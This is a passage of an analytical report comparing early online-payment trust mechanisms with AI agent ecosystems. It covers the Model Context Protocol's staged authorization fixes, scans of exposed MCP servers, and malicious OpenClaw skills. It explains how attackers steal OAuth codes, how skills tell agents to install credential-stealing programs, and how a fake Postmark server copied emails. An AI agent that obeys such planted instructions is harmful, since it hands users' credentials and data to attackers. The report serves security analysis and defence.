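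To buy something, the customer used a "dual signature", which signed two hashes together, one of the order details and one of the payment details. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. The shop received the order details and the payment hash, while the bank received the payment details and the order hash. Each computed the missing hash from the details it had and checked both hashes against the signature. This confirmed that the customer had approved this payment for this order, without the shop seeing the card number or the bank seeing what the customer bought.

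Jarupunphol and Mitchell, in *Measuring SSL and SET against e-commerce consumer requirements*, compare the two standards in detail. The main differences were these:

| | SSL | SET |
|---|---|---|
| Card number on its way to the shop | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| Card number once it arrives | The shop can read it | Normally only the bank can read it |
| Who vouches for the shop | Any authority the browser accepts | The shop's bank |
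| Proof that the cardholder approved | None | A digital signature |
| What the buyer needs | A web browser | A certificate and special software |
| What the shop needs | A certificate | A certificate, special software and a bank that supports SET |

Hardly anyone used SET. Paulson blames its complexity, much of which was unnecessary. Security wasn't the main problem, since Paulson and colleagues found only minor flaws when they checked SET's main phases with theorem-proving software. Jarupunphol and Mitchell add that SET was slow and expensive, and that customers couldn't easily shop from someone else's computer because their certificates were stored on their own. Even small obstacles can lose a sale. *On the Rise of Payment Firms* (Berg, 2022) used three million observations from an online retailer and found that about a quarter of customers gave up on a purchase when their preferred way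 to pay wasn't seamlessly available.

SET also needed buyers, shops and banks to adopt it together, whereas one shop could start using SSL and benefit immediately. In Australia, three of the four biggest banks wanted to see more demand from consumers before they supported SET, while merchants said there would be no mass demand until the banks supported it, as David, in *Get ready, SET, wait*, reported. Chase Manhattan was planning a second trial with a thousand customers and up to a dozen merchants when SSL was "already in wide use", according to Datamation's *On your mark, get SET, wait!*

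In the mailing-list discussion *the limits of crypto and authentication*, a former manager of the SET project at CyberCash, an early online payment company, writes that SET failed for many reasons, many of them economic. The manager adds that there was little effort to "bribe the merchants".

SET resembles some of the new payment systems for agents, which also use signatures to prove that a customer approved a purchase. Its failure doesn't mean that those systems will fail, because signing is much easier now that phones can do it, and an agent can fill in a long form for the customer.

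### Who paid for card fraud

Buyers had little reason to want SET because the law already protected them. Under the U.S. Code, a cardholder owes at most $50 for unauthorised use of a credit card, and the card issuer has to prove that the cardholder authorised a disputed payment. Congress passed this rule in 1970 and added protection against unfair billing in *The Fair Credit Billing Act* (1974). *Regulating Internet Payment Intermediaries* (Mann, 2004) explains that American cardholders can also withhold payment for a purchase they authorised if the seller fails to deliver as agreed. These rules were about two decades old when Net Market sold its CD.

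Britain also had a limit of £50. Bohm, Brown and Gladman (2000) show in *Electronic Commerce* that online buyers there were in an even better position. When someone pays over the phone or the web, the shop sees neither the card nor a signature. The card number alone can't prove that the cardholder approved the sale, because every shop that has handled the card knows it. If the cardholder denies the purchase and there is no evidence of delivery, the bank has to refund the money. It then recovers the money from the shop through a chargeback.

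If a thief had used Brandenberger's card number to buy the Sting CD, the losses would have been divided the same way whether or not the number had been encrypted. Brandenberger would have owed at most $50, and Net Market would probably have lost the CD, the $12.48 and perhaps a chargeback fee.

SET might have left buyers worse off by moving the risk of fraud from shops to them. Bohm and colleagues expected that a customer would find it hard to deny a purchase that carried a valid SET signature, even if a thief had taken over the customer's computer. Buyers would also have had to do extra work to use SET.

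Shoppers stayed with credit cards, which they used for at least 80% of online purchases in 2002, according to Mann. Mann also cites an estimate that the rate of card fraud was about thirty times higher online than overall. Rival electronic money systems, which worked more like cash, never caught on, and the best-known provider, DigiCash, went bankrupt.

This suggests that recourse mattered, but there are other explanations. Millions of people already had credit cards, which were easy to use online. Many of them also seem not to have felt protected. In a survey that Jarupunphol and Mitchell cite, 57% worried that someone would abuse their card number. People also can't have relied on rights they misunderstood. Mann describes a well-educated colleague who paid an online shop that failed before it shipped the goods, and who discovered only afterwards that the Visa card was a debit card, which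 didn't carry the same right to a refund.

The liability rules could still have helped people who knew nothing about them. A customer who got a refund after a fraud had less reason to give up online shopping. Shops carried the losses, so they had a strong reason to look for suspicious orders.

Putting so much risk on shops could also have slowed growth. Bohm and colleagues feared that chargebacks would hold back small companies that sold downloads and other online services, because these companies had no delivery address to check. Four years later, Mann saw "no signs of hindrance", although pornography sites had a persistent problem with customers who denied purchases they had made.

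Banks eventually got a stronger identity check into wide use with 3-D Secure, which asks for a password during an online purchase and is known to shoppers as Verified by Visa or Mastercard SecureCode. Ross Anderson writes on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper that it does "just about everything wrong" as engineering, yet it had more than 200 million registered cardholders. Shops adopted it because it moved their liability for fraud to the banks, which then moved it to cardholders. According to *Can We Fix the Security Economics of Federated Authentication?*, it also reduced the fees that shops paid. Despite its poor design, 3-D Secure succeeded where SET had failed because it benefited the shops that had to install it.

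The history of card payments is therefore a better argument for settling who pays when an agent makes a mistake than for requiring a full identity system before agents can shop, for which it is weak support. Banks that tell customers they must bear any losses if they use an agent are removing a protection that online shoppers had from the start.

### What a good reputation was worth on eBay

Card rules gave eBay's first customers much less protection. Most sellers were private individuals who couldn't accept credit cards, so buyers posted money orders or cashier's cheques. Sellers usually waited for the payment before sending the goods, and if the goods never arrived, the buyer had no card payment to dispute.

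eBay opened in September 1995 and added its feedback system in February 1996, long before most of its growth. By the start of 2002, more than 35 million Americans had taken part in online auctions, according to Sorkin (2002), in *Payment Methods for Consumer-to-Consumer Online Transactions*. eBay's sales that year came to $15 billion, compared with $4 billion at Amazon. By then many buyers were using PayPal, which could take the money from a credit card, so eBay's later growth didn't rest on feedback alone.

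After each sale, the buyer and seller could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 and leave a short comment. Every listing showed the seller's score, which was the number of people who had left positive ratings minus the number who had left negative ones. Sellers didn't have to prove their legal identity to buyers. They could register again under a new name, but their score went back to zero.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, ran a controlled experiment to measure what a good score was worth. Earlier studies had compared different sellers, so they couldn't easily separate the effect of a good reputation from that of better photographs, quicker replies or better goods. This experiment used one vintage postcard dealer with a score above 2,000 and only one negative rating. The dealer created seven new accounts, prepared 200 pairs of similar lots, and randomly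 assigned one lot in each pair to the established account and the other to a new one. Every buyer received the same service, and the two lots were listed in different weeks so that nobody would notice the pairing.

Two pairs were dropped because of a pricing mistake. In the remaining 198 pairs, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. Buyers were willing to pay the established account an estimated 8.1% more, or a little over a dollar on a $15 lot. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%.

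Loyal customers may also account for some of the difference. Among bidders on the established account's lots, 17% had previously left feedback for the dealer, compared with 11% of bidders on the new accounts' lots.

In a second experiment, the researchers gave three of the new accounts one or two negative ratings and compared them with new accounts that had none. They found no significant effect on sales or prices, though with only 35 pairs they could have missed a small one. They suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score and didn't click through to the details. Another study they cite found that the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay started displaying it in 2003. This suggests that a registry of agents' past behaviour will do little good unless those dealing with the agents check it.

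New accounts with little or no history sold more than half of their lots at only a modest discount, which is notable for the adoption claim. But the lots were cheap, and buyers were used to a site where sellers received negative ratings for only about 1% of sales. The experiment also measured what a good score was worth to one seller, so it couldn't show how many people would have used eBay if nobody had a score.

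The discount also made it costly to cheat and return under a new name. A seller who kept a buyer's $15 and started again would earn about $1.20 less on each later sale of that size, which would cancel the gain after 12 or 13 sales. That might deter someone who wanted to sell postcards for years, but not a thief who planned to disappear or one who listed a $1,500 guitar. Resnick and colleagues aren't sure why the system worked as well as it did. They suggest one possible reason is that becoming an eBay seller took enough time and skill to discourage dishonest people. That barrier would be much lower for someone with an AI agent.

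### Taobao and Alipay

The Chinese company Alibaba opened Taobao, a marketplace similar to eBay, in May 2003. That October it introduced Alipay to deal with the risk that a buyer would pay and get nothing. Alipay held the buyer's payment in escrow and told the seller that it had arrived. The seller then shipped the goods, and Alipay released the money once the buyer confirmed receiving them. This assured the seller that the buyer had paid, and it let the buyer complain before the seller received the money.

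Taobao later beat eBay's Chinese site, and people often give Alipay much of the credit. This is plausible because few Chinese shoppers had credit cards in 2003, and Alipay's escrow gave them recourse that Americans already had through their card companies.

But the evidence rests mostly on timing. Taobao also let people list goods for free while eBay's site charged fees, and it let buyers chat with sellers before they bought. The number of Chinese internet users was growing quickly as well. Any of these could have produced much of the growth. A convincing test would have been to offer escrow on a random selection of similar listings and compare their sales with the rest.

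eBay's history shows at least that a marketplace can grow without widespread escrow. Buyers there could use escrow services too, but Resnick and colleagues report that they seldom did. Escrow was probably more valuable in China because the alternatives were worse.

### Recourse compared with identity

Most of the mechanisms that people relied on arrived before the bulk of the growth, although several came after the first sales:

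| Mechanism | Introduced | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on cardholders' liability in the United States | 1970 | Before the web |
| SSL | 1995 | After the first web sales, before most growth |
| eBay feedback | 1996 | Five months after eBay opened |
| SET | 1997 | While sales were growing, but hardly anyone used it |
| Alipay escrow | 2003 | Five months after Taobao opened |
| 3-D Secure | 2000s | After online shopping was well established |

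The history of online commerce does not fully support either side. Those who would deploy agents first can point out that eBay and Taobao each opened without the trust mechanism it later became known for. But each added that mechanism within months, while it was still small and could change the rules for all its users on its own. Those who would build trust infrastructure first can cite card law and SSL, but SET, the most complete system, failed.

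For purchases from online shops, recourse seems to have mattered more than proof of the buyer's identity. For years, shops sold to people they couldn't identify and treated fraud as a cost of doing business. eBay is the main exception, since its early buyers had little recourse and relied on sellers' reputations. But even those buyers only needed each seller to keep the same name from one sale to the next, not to link it to a legal identity.

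Recovering money from a card payment did depend on the shop's identity, although shoppers never saw this. The shop had a contract and an account with a bank in the card network, so a bank could reverse a payment without the buyer knowing who owned the shop. An agent that pays an established shop by card can use the same arrangement, but a cryptocurrency payment has no bank in the middle that can reverse it.

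## The Model Context Protocol, released without authorization and secured in stages

The first online shops could rely on card rules that were older than the web. MCP also started with some existing protection, because it first connected programs on one computer, where the operating system already controls what each program may do. That protection disappeared when people put MCP servers on the internet. The protocol did not include authorization when Anthropic released it in November 2024, and the maintainers added and revised authorization in four releases over the next 20 months.

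MCP is the best-documented case of an agent standard that shipped early. Every revision has a public changelog, and researchers have twice scanned the internet to see what people deployed.

### Why a local protocol could do without authorization

In mid-2024 David Soria Parra was building tools for Anthropic's own developers and got tired of copying text between the Claude desktop app and a code editor. MCP's creators told Latent Space that the idea came from "two guys in a room" and that the protocol took a few months to build. The AI app started each MCP server as a separate program on the same machine and exchanged text with it directly.

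Nobody on the internet can reach a local server, and a login would add little to the access it already has. If the server needs an outside service, such as an airline's booking system, the user can store the airline's key in the server's settings. In a GitHub discussion called *Authentication*, which began soon after the release, one developer described the local case as "essentially a solved problem".

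On the internet, the same server has a public address, and anyone who finds the address can send requests. The server may also have thousands of users, so for each request it needs to work out whose bookings the sender is allowed to see.

Most people ran their servers locally at first, according to AWS's *Open Protocols for Agent Interoperability Part 2*. But the first specification already included a way to connect over the web, which the March 2025 revision replaced. MCP's local origins explain why authorization was a low priority, but not why the release allowed remote connections with no standard way to protect them. A simpler reason appears in a reply in *Authentication*, apparently from the maintainers, who said they had thought about the problem but "definitely not enough to bake something into the spec yet".

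Anyone who wanted to share a server with colleagues had to improvise. One participant in the discussion built a gatekeeper program to screen requests before they reached the server.

### Four revisions in 20 months

The March 2025 changelog from Model Context Protocol (2025) begins with an authorization framework based on OAuth 2.1. Simplified, a traveller's app would use it to connect to an airline like this:

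1. The app asks the airline's MCP server for the traveller's bookings. The server refuses and directs the app to an authorization server, which handles logins.
2. The app registers with the authorization server, gives a return address for the result, and receives an ID.
3. The authorization server asks the traveller to log in and approve the app's request.
4. If the traveller agrees, the authorization server sends a one-time code to the return address.
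5. The app exchanges the code for an access token and attaches the token to every later request.

In the March version, the MCP server had to log users in and issue tokens, which worked poorly for large companies because they already have central login systems. The June version gave these jobs to a separate authorization server, according to Parecki (2025), an OAuth specialist who worked on the revision. Latent Space's *One Year of MCP* says the March version wasn't ready for large companies and the June version fixed the problem.

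The June revision also dealt with malicious servers. Suppose a traveller connects the app to a fake weather service, which directs the app to the airline's authorization server. The traveller logs in, and the app hands the weather service a token that also works at the airline. The June changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2025) requires apps to name the server they want a token for, so the airline can reject any token issued for the weather service.

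People had suggested the main idea behind the June version before the March version came out. In *Authentication*, one participant proposed treating an MCP server as a provider of resources that leaves logins to other services, and someone from the login company Auth0 agreed. The maintainers could have avoided the March design by following that advice, but it came from specialists who joined the discussion because MCP was already public. They might not have joined an earlier, private design process.

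MCP had relied on dynamic client registration, which is open to any app, so an attacker can register too, perhaps under a familiar name. The November 2025 revision recommended a replacement called Client ID Metadata Documents, in which an app's ID is a web address where its maker publishes the app's details (Model Context Protocol, 2025). To impersonate the app, an attacker would need control of that address.

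The November revision also let apps ask for permissions in steps, so a traveller could let an app see bookings now and decide later whether it may cancel them. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) notes that the revision also calls for the user's consent before an app installs or runs a local server. This addresses the danger of malicious local servers, which authorization can't, because a program on the user's own computer can do damage without logging in.

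The latest revision, released in July 2026, closes a "mix-up" hole (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When an app uses several authorization servers, an attacker who runs one of them could trick the app into sending that server a code that another server issued. Apps must now check the issuer's name, if the response includes one, before they exchange a code. The revision also deprecated dynamic registration, which still works but shouldn't be used in new software.

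The July revision also made an older safeguard, elicitation, easier to use. Elicitation lets a server ask the user to confirm an action, but it had needed a connection that stayed open. Supabase, a database company, couldn't easily offer it because its server didn't keep track of sessions. After the redesign, Supabase's head of product looked forward to asking users to confirm before a query deletes their data.

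| Version | Main security change | Problem it addressed |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | None | None |
| March 2025 | Authorization based on OAuth 2.1 | Remote servers had no standard way to check who was asking |
| June 2025 | Separate authorization servers, and tokens for one named server | Companies couldn't easily use their own login systems, and malicious servers could obtain tokens |
| November 2025 | New registration method, and permissions in steps | Servers couldn't tell who was registering, and apps could ask for too much at once |
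| July 2026 | Check on who issued a code, and deprecation of the old registration method | Attackers could confuse apps that used several authorization servers |

Authorization is still optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), according to its current documentation. An internet server that uses authorization "SHOULD" follow the specification, a term that in standards language allows exceptions for good reasons. The stricter "MUST" requirements apply only to those who have adopted the specification. An airline could therefore put customers' bookings on a server with no authorization and still comply with MCP. The exemption makes sense for some servers, since one that publishes weather forecasts doesn't need to identify its users.

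Even a server that follows every recommendation has only part of the trust infrastructure it might need. It can check that a traveller approved an app, but MCP doesn't link the agent to a person or company that would answer for its actions. The July changelog from Model Context Protocol (2026) recommends that every request identify the app that sent it, but the app supplies this information itself. Model Context Protocol leaves the identity and origin of servers to separate projects.

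### What researchers found on live servers

For *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched for remote MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for machines connected to the internet. They found 28,715 candidates, sent each one MCP's opening message, and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. They checked 100 of these by hand, and 99 were real MCP servers.

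About 41% of the servers let anyone use their tools without authentication. Another 29% relied on a fixed key or token, and 30% used OAuth.

The 41% figure probably overstates the danger. Zhou and colleagues checked a random sample of the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 of a company's customer records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses. The company had meant the server for internal use and left out authentication by mistake. Zhou and colleagues don't give the size of their sample, so readers can't estimate from it how many of the other open servers hold real data.

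The figures also count network addresses, and one operator may have many. When the researchers examined 1,118 OAuth servers more closely, they removed 387 as redundant, for instance because several addresses led to the same deployment. A few operators with many open servers could have raised the 41% considerably.

Zhou and colleagues then tested how well servers had implemented OAuth. Of the 2,428 that used it, 1,118 appeared to offer dynamic registration, which the test needed in order to run without manual setup. After removing duplicates, servers that didn't work and servers that they couldn't access, the researchers had 119 left. All 119 had at least one flaw, and the paper counts 325 flaws in total. (Its figures for the nine types of flaw add up to 335, so there is a small error somewhere.) The four most common were:

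| Flaw | Servers, out of 119 | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can register an app with any return address | 114 | An attacker can have a victim's code sent to the attacker's website |
| The server accepts requests without PKCE, or with a weak form of it | 81 | A thief who intercepts a code may be able to use it |
| The approval page doesn't show the return address | 72 | The victim can't see where the code will go |
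| The server doesn't properly check the return address | 28 | An attacker may be able to substitute another address |

PKCE protects the one-time code. The app generates a secret, sends a scrambled version of it with the first request, and sends the original when it exchanges the code. A thief who has only the code can't complete the exchange.

To exploit the first flaw, an attacker registers an app whose return address is the attacker's own website, then sends the victim a link to the genuine login page. If the victim clicks the link, logs in and approves the request, the authorization server sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and takes over the victim's session. For ethical reasons, Zhou and colleagues didn't take over any real users' accounts, so their results measure how exposed servers were, not how often anyone attacked them.

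Dynamic registration was a good example of learning from use, but it also led to the most common flaw. The specification is partly to blame, because its March 2025 version recommended dynamic registration. A developer who followed that recommendation without limiting return addresses would have failed the test.

The finding that all 119 servers tested had a flaw needs two qualifications. First, they were less than 5% of the servers using OAuth, and probably not the best protected, because they all allowed dynamic registration and the researchers had to leave out 316 servers with strict corporate access controls. Second, OAuth is hard to implement correctly anywhere. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

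### Why a second study found something different

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports that 91.8% of audited MCP servers lacked OAuth. The samples in this study and the first are too different to compare, so the two results aren't evidence that security was getting worse.

Padilla, an independent security researcher, ran four searches for MCP servers in July 2026, using 11 sources that included GitHub, software registries, MCP server directories, FOFA and Shodan. Padilla confirmed 640 servers and tested 414 of them for a wide range of weaknesses, while Zhou and colleagues concentrated on authentication.

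The main difference is that Padilla excluded servers that responded to the opening message with an authentication error, which removed many of the servers most likely to use OAuth. If the first study, by Zhou and colleagues, had dropped nine in ten of the servers that required a key or login, about 93% of the remaining servers would have lacked OAuth.

A server without OAuth can still require authentication, such as a fixed key. Padilla notes this when presenting the results but later refers to a "91.8% rate of unauthenticated servers", which the data don't support. In Padilla's third search, 106 of 464 servers, or 23%, let anyone use their tools without a credential, which is a closer match for the first study's 41%. The lower figure doesn't show an improvement either, since the search found servers in different places and again left out those that refused the opening message.

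*Exposed by Design* is more useful for showing what an open server can expose. Across the 640 servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that offered to run commands on the host machine without a credential. Some may have been sandboxes built for that purpose, but on an ordinary company server a stranger could use such a tool to read or delete files.

Padilla also reported 68 vulnerabilities to the software's maintainers. One document-processing server would fetch any web address it received, apparently including an internal address where Amazon's cloud supplies credentials. Authentication would have let fewer people exploit this, but the developer would still have had to fix the tool. One researcher judged which vulnerabilities counted as confirmed, and acknowledges the risk of bias.

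### How far deployed servers lag behind the standard

MCP's history can be read as support for shipping first. The maintainers fixed the worst problems in the authorization design within seven months of release and kept improving it while MCP spread quickly. By April 2026 they were presenting control as a benefit of MCP. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Maintainer Roundtable* (2026), Clare Liguori of AWS said that companies value MCP because it gives them a place to apply authentication and other rules to agents.

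But a new specification protects users only after several other parties have acted on it. The speed at which they did so varied widely:

- GitHub's server supported the July 2026 version five days before its official release, according to GitHub (2026).
- In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one, which was then about two months old.
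- WorkOS's *Resource indicators for MCP Auth* (2026) announced in May 2026 that the company's login service could restrict a token to one MCP server. The specification had required apps to request this since June 2025.

The WorkOS example shows why delays matter even when others comply. An app must name the server the token is for, whether or not the authorization server supports the feature. If the authorization server ignores the name, the user lacks the protection even though the app followed the rules.

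Zhou and colleagues think the flaws they found come partly from this mismatch between a rapidly changing specification and rushed deployments. Many developers seem to have built just enough of OAuth to make a connection work. The revisions probably made their work harder, since developers who carefully followed the March 2025 specification had to change their designs in June. The maintainers write that implementers still spend most of their integration time on authorization.

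Old weaknesses could become less common without anyone repairing them if developers replace their servers often and newer software is secure by default. Of the 464 servers that Padilla found in the third search, 42% had disappeared three days later, though some were probably just offline. The servers that Padilla rated critical lasted longer, and only nine of the 41 (22%) had disappeared.

MCP therefore only partly supports the claim that safeguards are hard to add later. Changing the standard was fairly easy because a small group of maintainers controlled it, and companies with their own engineers could update quickly. But nobody can make developers secure servers they set up a year ago and forgot about. This fits the middle position's prediction that retrofits work when one party is in charge and are slow otherwise. However, most of the neglected servers may not contain anything worth stealing.

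### Would mandatory authentication at launch have helped?

A written requirement alone would probably have achieved little. MCP has required apps to use PKCE since March 2025, yet 81 of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested accepted requests without it or with a weak form of it. Nobody checks a server before it goes online, so developers can ignore a requirement as easily as a recommendation.

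Secure defaults in the software would have been more effective. Padilla argues that MCP's development tools made an open internet server the easiest kind to create, and recommends requiring OAuth unless the developer deliberately turns it off. (Padilla also writes that web connections were added after the original protocol, which the changelog contradicts.) Developers building demos would have turned it off, so the share of open servers might have stayed high. But the company that exposed its customer records had left out authentication by mistake, and might have noticed if it had needed to turn off OAuth first.

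To require authorization from the start, the maintainers would also have needed a suitable design. Their March 2025 design did not suit large companies, which might have built workarounds or stayed away if it had been compulsory at launch. A review by a few OAuth specialists before the launch might have produced something closer to the June version, since outsiders were so quick to suggest that design. The review might still have missed the problems with dynamic registration, which hardly anyone had used before MCP.

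A requirement that applied only to internet servers might not have slowed MCP's early growth much. Local servers would have remained just as easy to build, and an early developer in another GitHub discussion, *Improvements for remote MCP*, called the local-first approach "fantastic for rapid prototyping". Later growth also suggests that security work didn't deter many people. OpenAI and Google announced support for MCP within weeks of the first authorization rules, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that monthly downloads quadrupled in 2026, as the rules got stricter. However, this growth is weak evidence about the effect of a mandate, because developers could ignore rules they found too difficult.

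The least disruptive way to put safeguards first would have been to release MCP for local use in November 2024 and hold back web connections until authorization was ready. On the actual timetable, that would have meant waiting four months for a first version of authorization, or almost seven for one that suited companies. Some developers would have built their own remote connections in the meantime, perhaps with worse security. But most could have started work immediately, and the first official way to put an MCP server on the internet would have included a way to control who could use it.

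## Malicious skills and security breaches in agent ecosystems

MCP's authorization rules were little help to OpenClaw users, who downloaded skills written by strangers and gave those skills nearly all of the agent's powers. OpenClaw's skill repository, ClawHub, is a good place to test the harm claim because several research groups have examined almost everything on it.

### What OpenClaw users handed over

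Besides email, people connect OpenClaw to WhatsApp, calendars and notes, according to the security company Koi (2026). Bitdefender's *Technical Advisory* (2026) reports that many also let it read the whole disk or run any command because narrower permissions get in the way. Riley describes this as handing over "all your digital keys" to software just downloaded from the internet.

A skill inherits the agent's powers. Snyk (2026), which sells software-security tools, explains that an installed skill could run commands, change files, use stored passwords and send messages as the user. It could also write to the agent's memory, which persists between sessions.

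In early February 2026, anyone with a text file of instructions and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill for OpenClaw. Nobody reviewed skills before publication, and OpenClaw didn't isolate them from the rest of the computer by default. Daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 by early February.

Most of the harmful skills looked like ordinary tools, such as a cryptocurrency tracker or a YouTube summariser, but came with instructions for the user or agent to install another program first. In the largest campaign, that program stole passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency keys. *MalSkillBench* (2026) found a fake requirement of this kind in 607 of 703 malicious ClawHub skills. Attackers also inflated download counts and ratings so that their skills ranked above legitimate ones, according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026).

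### Where the 12–20% estimate comes from

The two ends of Riley's range match studies from early February 2026. Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%, with a researcher validating every finding. Bitdefender's scanner flagged almost 900 skills, which the company put at "nearly 20%" of the total, but its researchers examined only about 400 closely. A second Bitdefender article, *Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, gives 17% for the first week of February but doesn't state how many skills the company analysed.

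Snyk's reviewers confirmed harmful payloads in 76 of the skills the study scanned, or 1.9%. That is a minimum, because they checked hundreds of skills by hand, not all of them. The study also found critical security issues in 13.4% of the skills, but this is weaker support for the earlier range than it seems, because the category includes passwords that developers left in their skills by accident.

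Other studies also found lower rates. *ClawdPwned* audited 2,556 ClawHub skills and judged 49 likely to be malicious. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang et al., 2026) searched a much larger collection from April. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) published ClawHub's own automated verdicts from the end of May. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) studied two other registries and used the strictest definition.

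| Study | Skills examined | What counted as malicious | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | About 5,000 on ClawHub, early February | Mostly a scanner's judgement | Almost 900 (about 18%) |
| Koi | All 2,857 on ClawHub, around 1 February | Malware, hidden access or stolen credentials, validated by a researcher | 341 (11.9%) |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and another registry, 5 February | A harmful payload that reviewers confirmed | At least 76 (1.9%) |
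| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | "Likely malicious" | 49 (1.9%) |
| Zhao and colleagues | 66,157 on ClawHub, 20 April | Flagged by software, run in isolation and confirmed by hand | 627 (0.9%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 on ClawHub, 31 May | The registry's automated verdict | 206 (0.3%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two other registries, January | Harmful behaviour plus signs of intent | 157 (0.2%) |

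Much of the difference comes from timing. ClawHub grew more than twentyfold between Koi's audit and the end of May, and the number of malicious skills didn't grow as fast. By 16 February Koi had found 824, but ClawHub then had over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had already fallen below 8%.

A few prolific attackers also distort the early figures. Koi attributed 335 of the 341 malicious skills it found to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Without them, 6 in 2,522 skills would have been malicious, or about 0.2%. In the April collection, two publishers accounted for 88% of the malicious skills.

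Estimates of how common malicious skills are also depend on the definition. In May, ClawHub's system rated 206 skills malicious and another 25,504 "suspicious". A suspicious skill may simply need a lot of access to do its job. The same data could therefore support an estimate of 0.3% or 38%, depending on whether a researcher counted the suspicious skills.

Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) show in *Context Matters* how unreliable such warnings can be. For 2,887 cases that two scanning tools had flagged, they compared the skill with the software project it came from, and only 15 still looked suspicious. They had to leave out ClawHub because its skills don't come with a surrounding project, so their result can't be used to correct the ClawHub estimates.

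Riley's range therefore fairly describes ClawHub at its worst, in early February. By the time Riley's article appeared in June, the share of skills confirmed as malicious was probably 1% or less.

These percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing a malicious skill. If, hypothetically, each honest skill had 50 times as many installations as each of the 341 malicious skills Koi found, the malicious ones would make up 12% of listings but only about 0.3% of installations. Malicious skills can also make up a larger share of installations than of listings. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that one family reached 1.7 million downloads by August.

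### The checks ClawHub added

OpenClaw's developers responded quickly once researchers published their findings:

| Date in 2026 | New check |
|---|---|
| By 2 February | Users could report a skill, and ClawHub hid it after more than three reports |
| 7 February | VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, began checking every published skill |
| By 31 May | ClawHub combined three kinds of scan with other information to reach a verdict |
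| 17 June | ClawHub tightened its rules on official-looking names |

VirusTotal checks each skill for known malware and uses an AI model to summarise what the skill actually does. ClawHub approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It also rescans every active skill daily, because a publisher can add harmful code later. The Hacker News (2026) describes the reporting feature, and Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* gives the date of the VirusTotal announcement.

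The June change followed a report that third parties were publishing packages under names that seemed to belong to OpenClaw or ClawHub. *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* (Underhill, 2026) describes this practice as a supply-chain risk. *ClawHub插件市场现23个冒名官方技能*, an AI-generated news item from DoNews, reports that researchers found 23 such packages but no evidence of harmful code in them, and that ClawHub removed them within two days.

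These checks seem to have helped. When Zhao and colleagues looked again on 15 July, they found only 23 of their 627 malicious skills in the registry, and ClawHub had labelled all 23 as malicious or suspicious. But some malicious skills apparently stayed listed for over two months. Bitdefender had found 354 from one publisher in February, and the April collection contained the same number from that publisher. ClawHub may have blocked people from downloading them, though.

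*MalSkills* (2026) identified 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills that had got past security checks in three registries, including ClawHub. OpenClaw's developers had warned that scanning was "not a silver bullet", since a harmful instruction in plain English doesn't look like a virus.

Detection is difficult partly because scanners look for different things. Koc and colleagues found that 82% of the skills flagged by any of ClawHub's three scanners were flagged by only one. VirusTotal caught most of the skills ultimately judged malicious, while a tool that looks for risky instructions and permissions caught 7% of them. Combining the scanners catches more attacks but also produces more warnings, and users are likely to ignore warnings that appear on more than a third of all skills.

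ClawHub's response supports the view that a safeguard is easy to add when one organisation runs the system. It gives less support for waiting until after deployment to design one, because the threat was well known. Koi's researchers had seen attackers target other software registries in the same way, and Koc and colleagues write that extension marketplaces "repeatedly outgrow their trust infrastructure".

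Even a crude limit on uploads might have slowed the first campaign. By 5 February, the security company Antiy had linked at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. If ClawHub had allowed each new account five skills a day, that account would have needed 136 days. The attackers could have used more accounts, but even if the twelve had split the uploads equally, they would have needed about 20 days, which would have given researchers time to notice.

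Tying each skill to a verified identity would have hindered the attackers further. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* notes that no marketplace does this, so nobody could distinguish the twelve accounts from honest newcomers in advance. But Bitdefender suspects that attackers had taken over several legitimate accounts, including one from 2016, and a stolen account would pass an identity check. Collecting identities also creates a risk of leaks. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's public interface revealed publishers' private email addresses. By the end of May, ClawHub's operators had proposed cryptographic signatures for skills but had not yet introduced them.

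### Unvetted add-ons and stolen credentials

The ClawHub studies count attempted attacks rather than victims, and Snyk says it does not assume that every malicious skill compromised someone. Incidents that exposed real systems or data are better evidence of harm, but many lists of agent breaches mix them with researchers' demonstrations. For example, *A Timeline of Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security Breaches* (Maheshwar, 2025) includes experiments in which researchers extracted WhatsApp messages and private code. These experiments show that such attacks are possible, but they are not evidence that attackers have carried them out.

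The same timeline describes a real attack from September 2025. Someone published an MCP server that posed as one for the email service Postmark and secretly copied users' emails to the attacker. A registry that let only Postmark publish under its name would probably have prevented this. An approval step that showed every recipient might have revealed the extra copy. Rollback would not have helped, because the attacker already had the emails.

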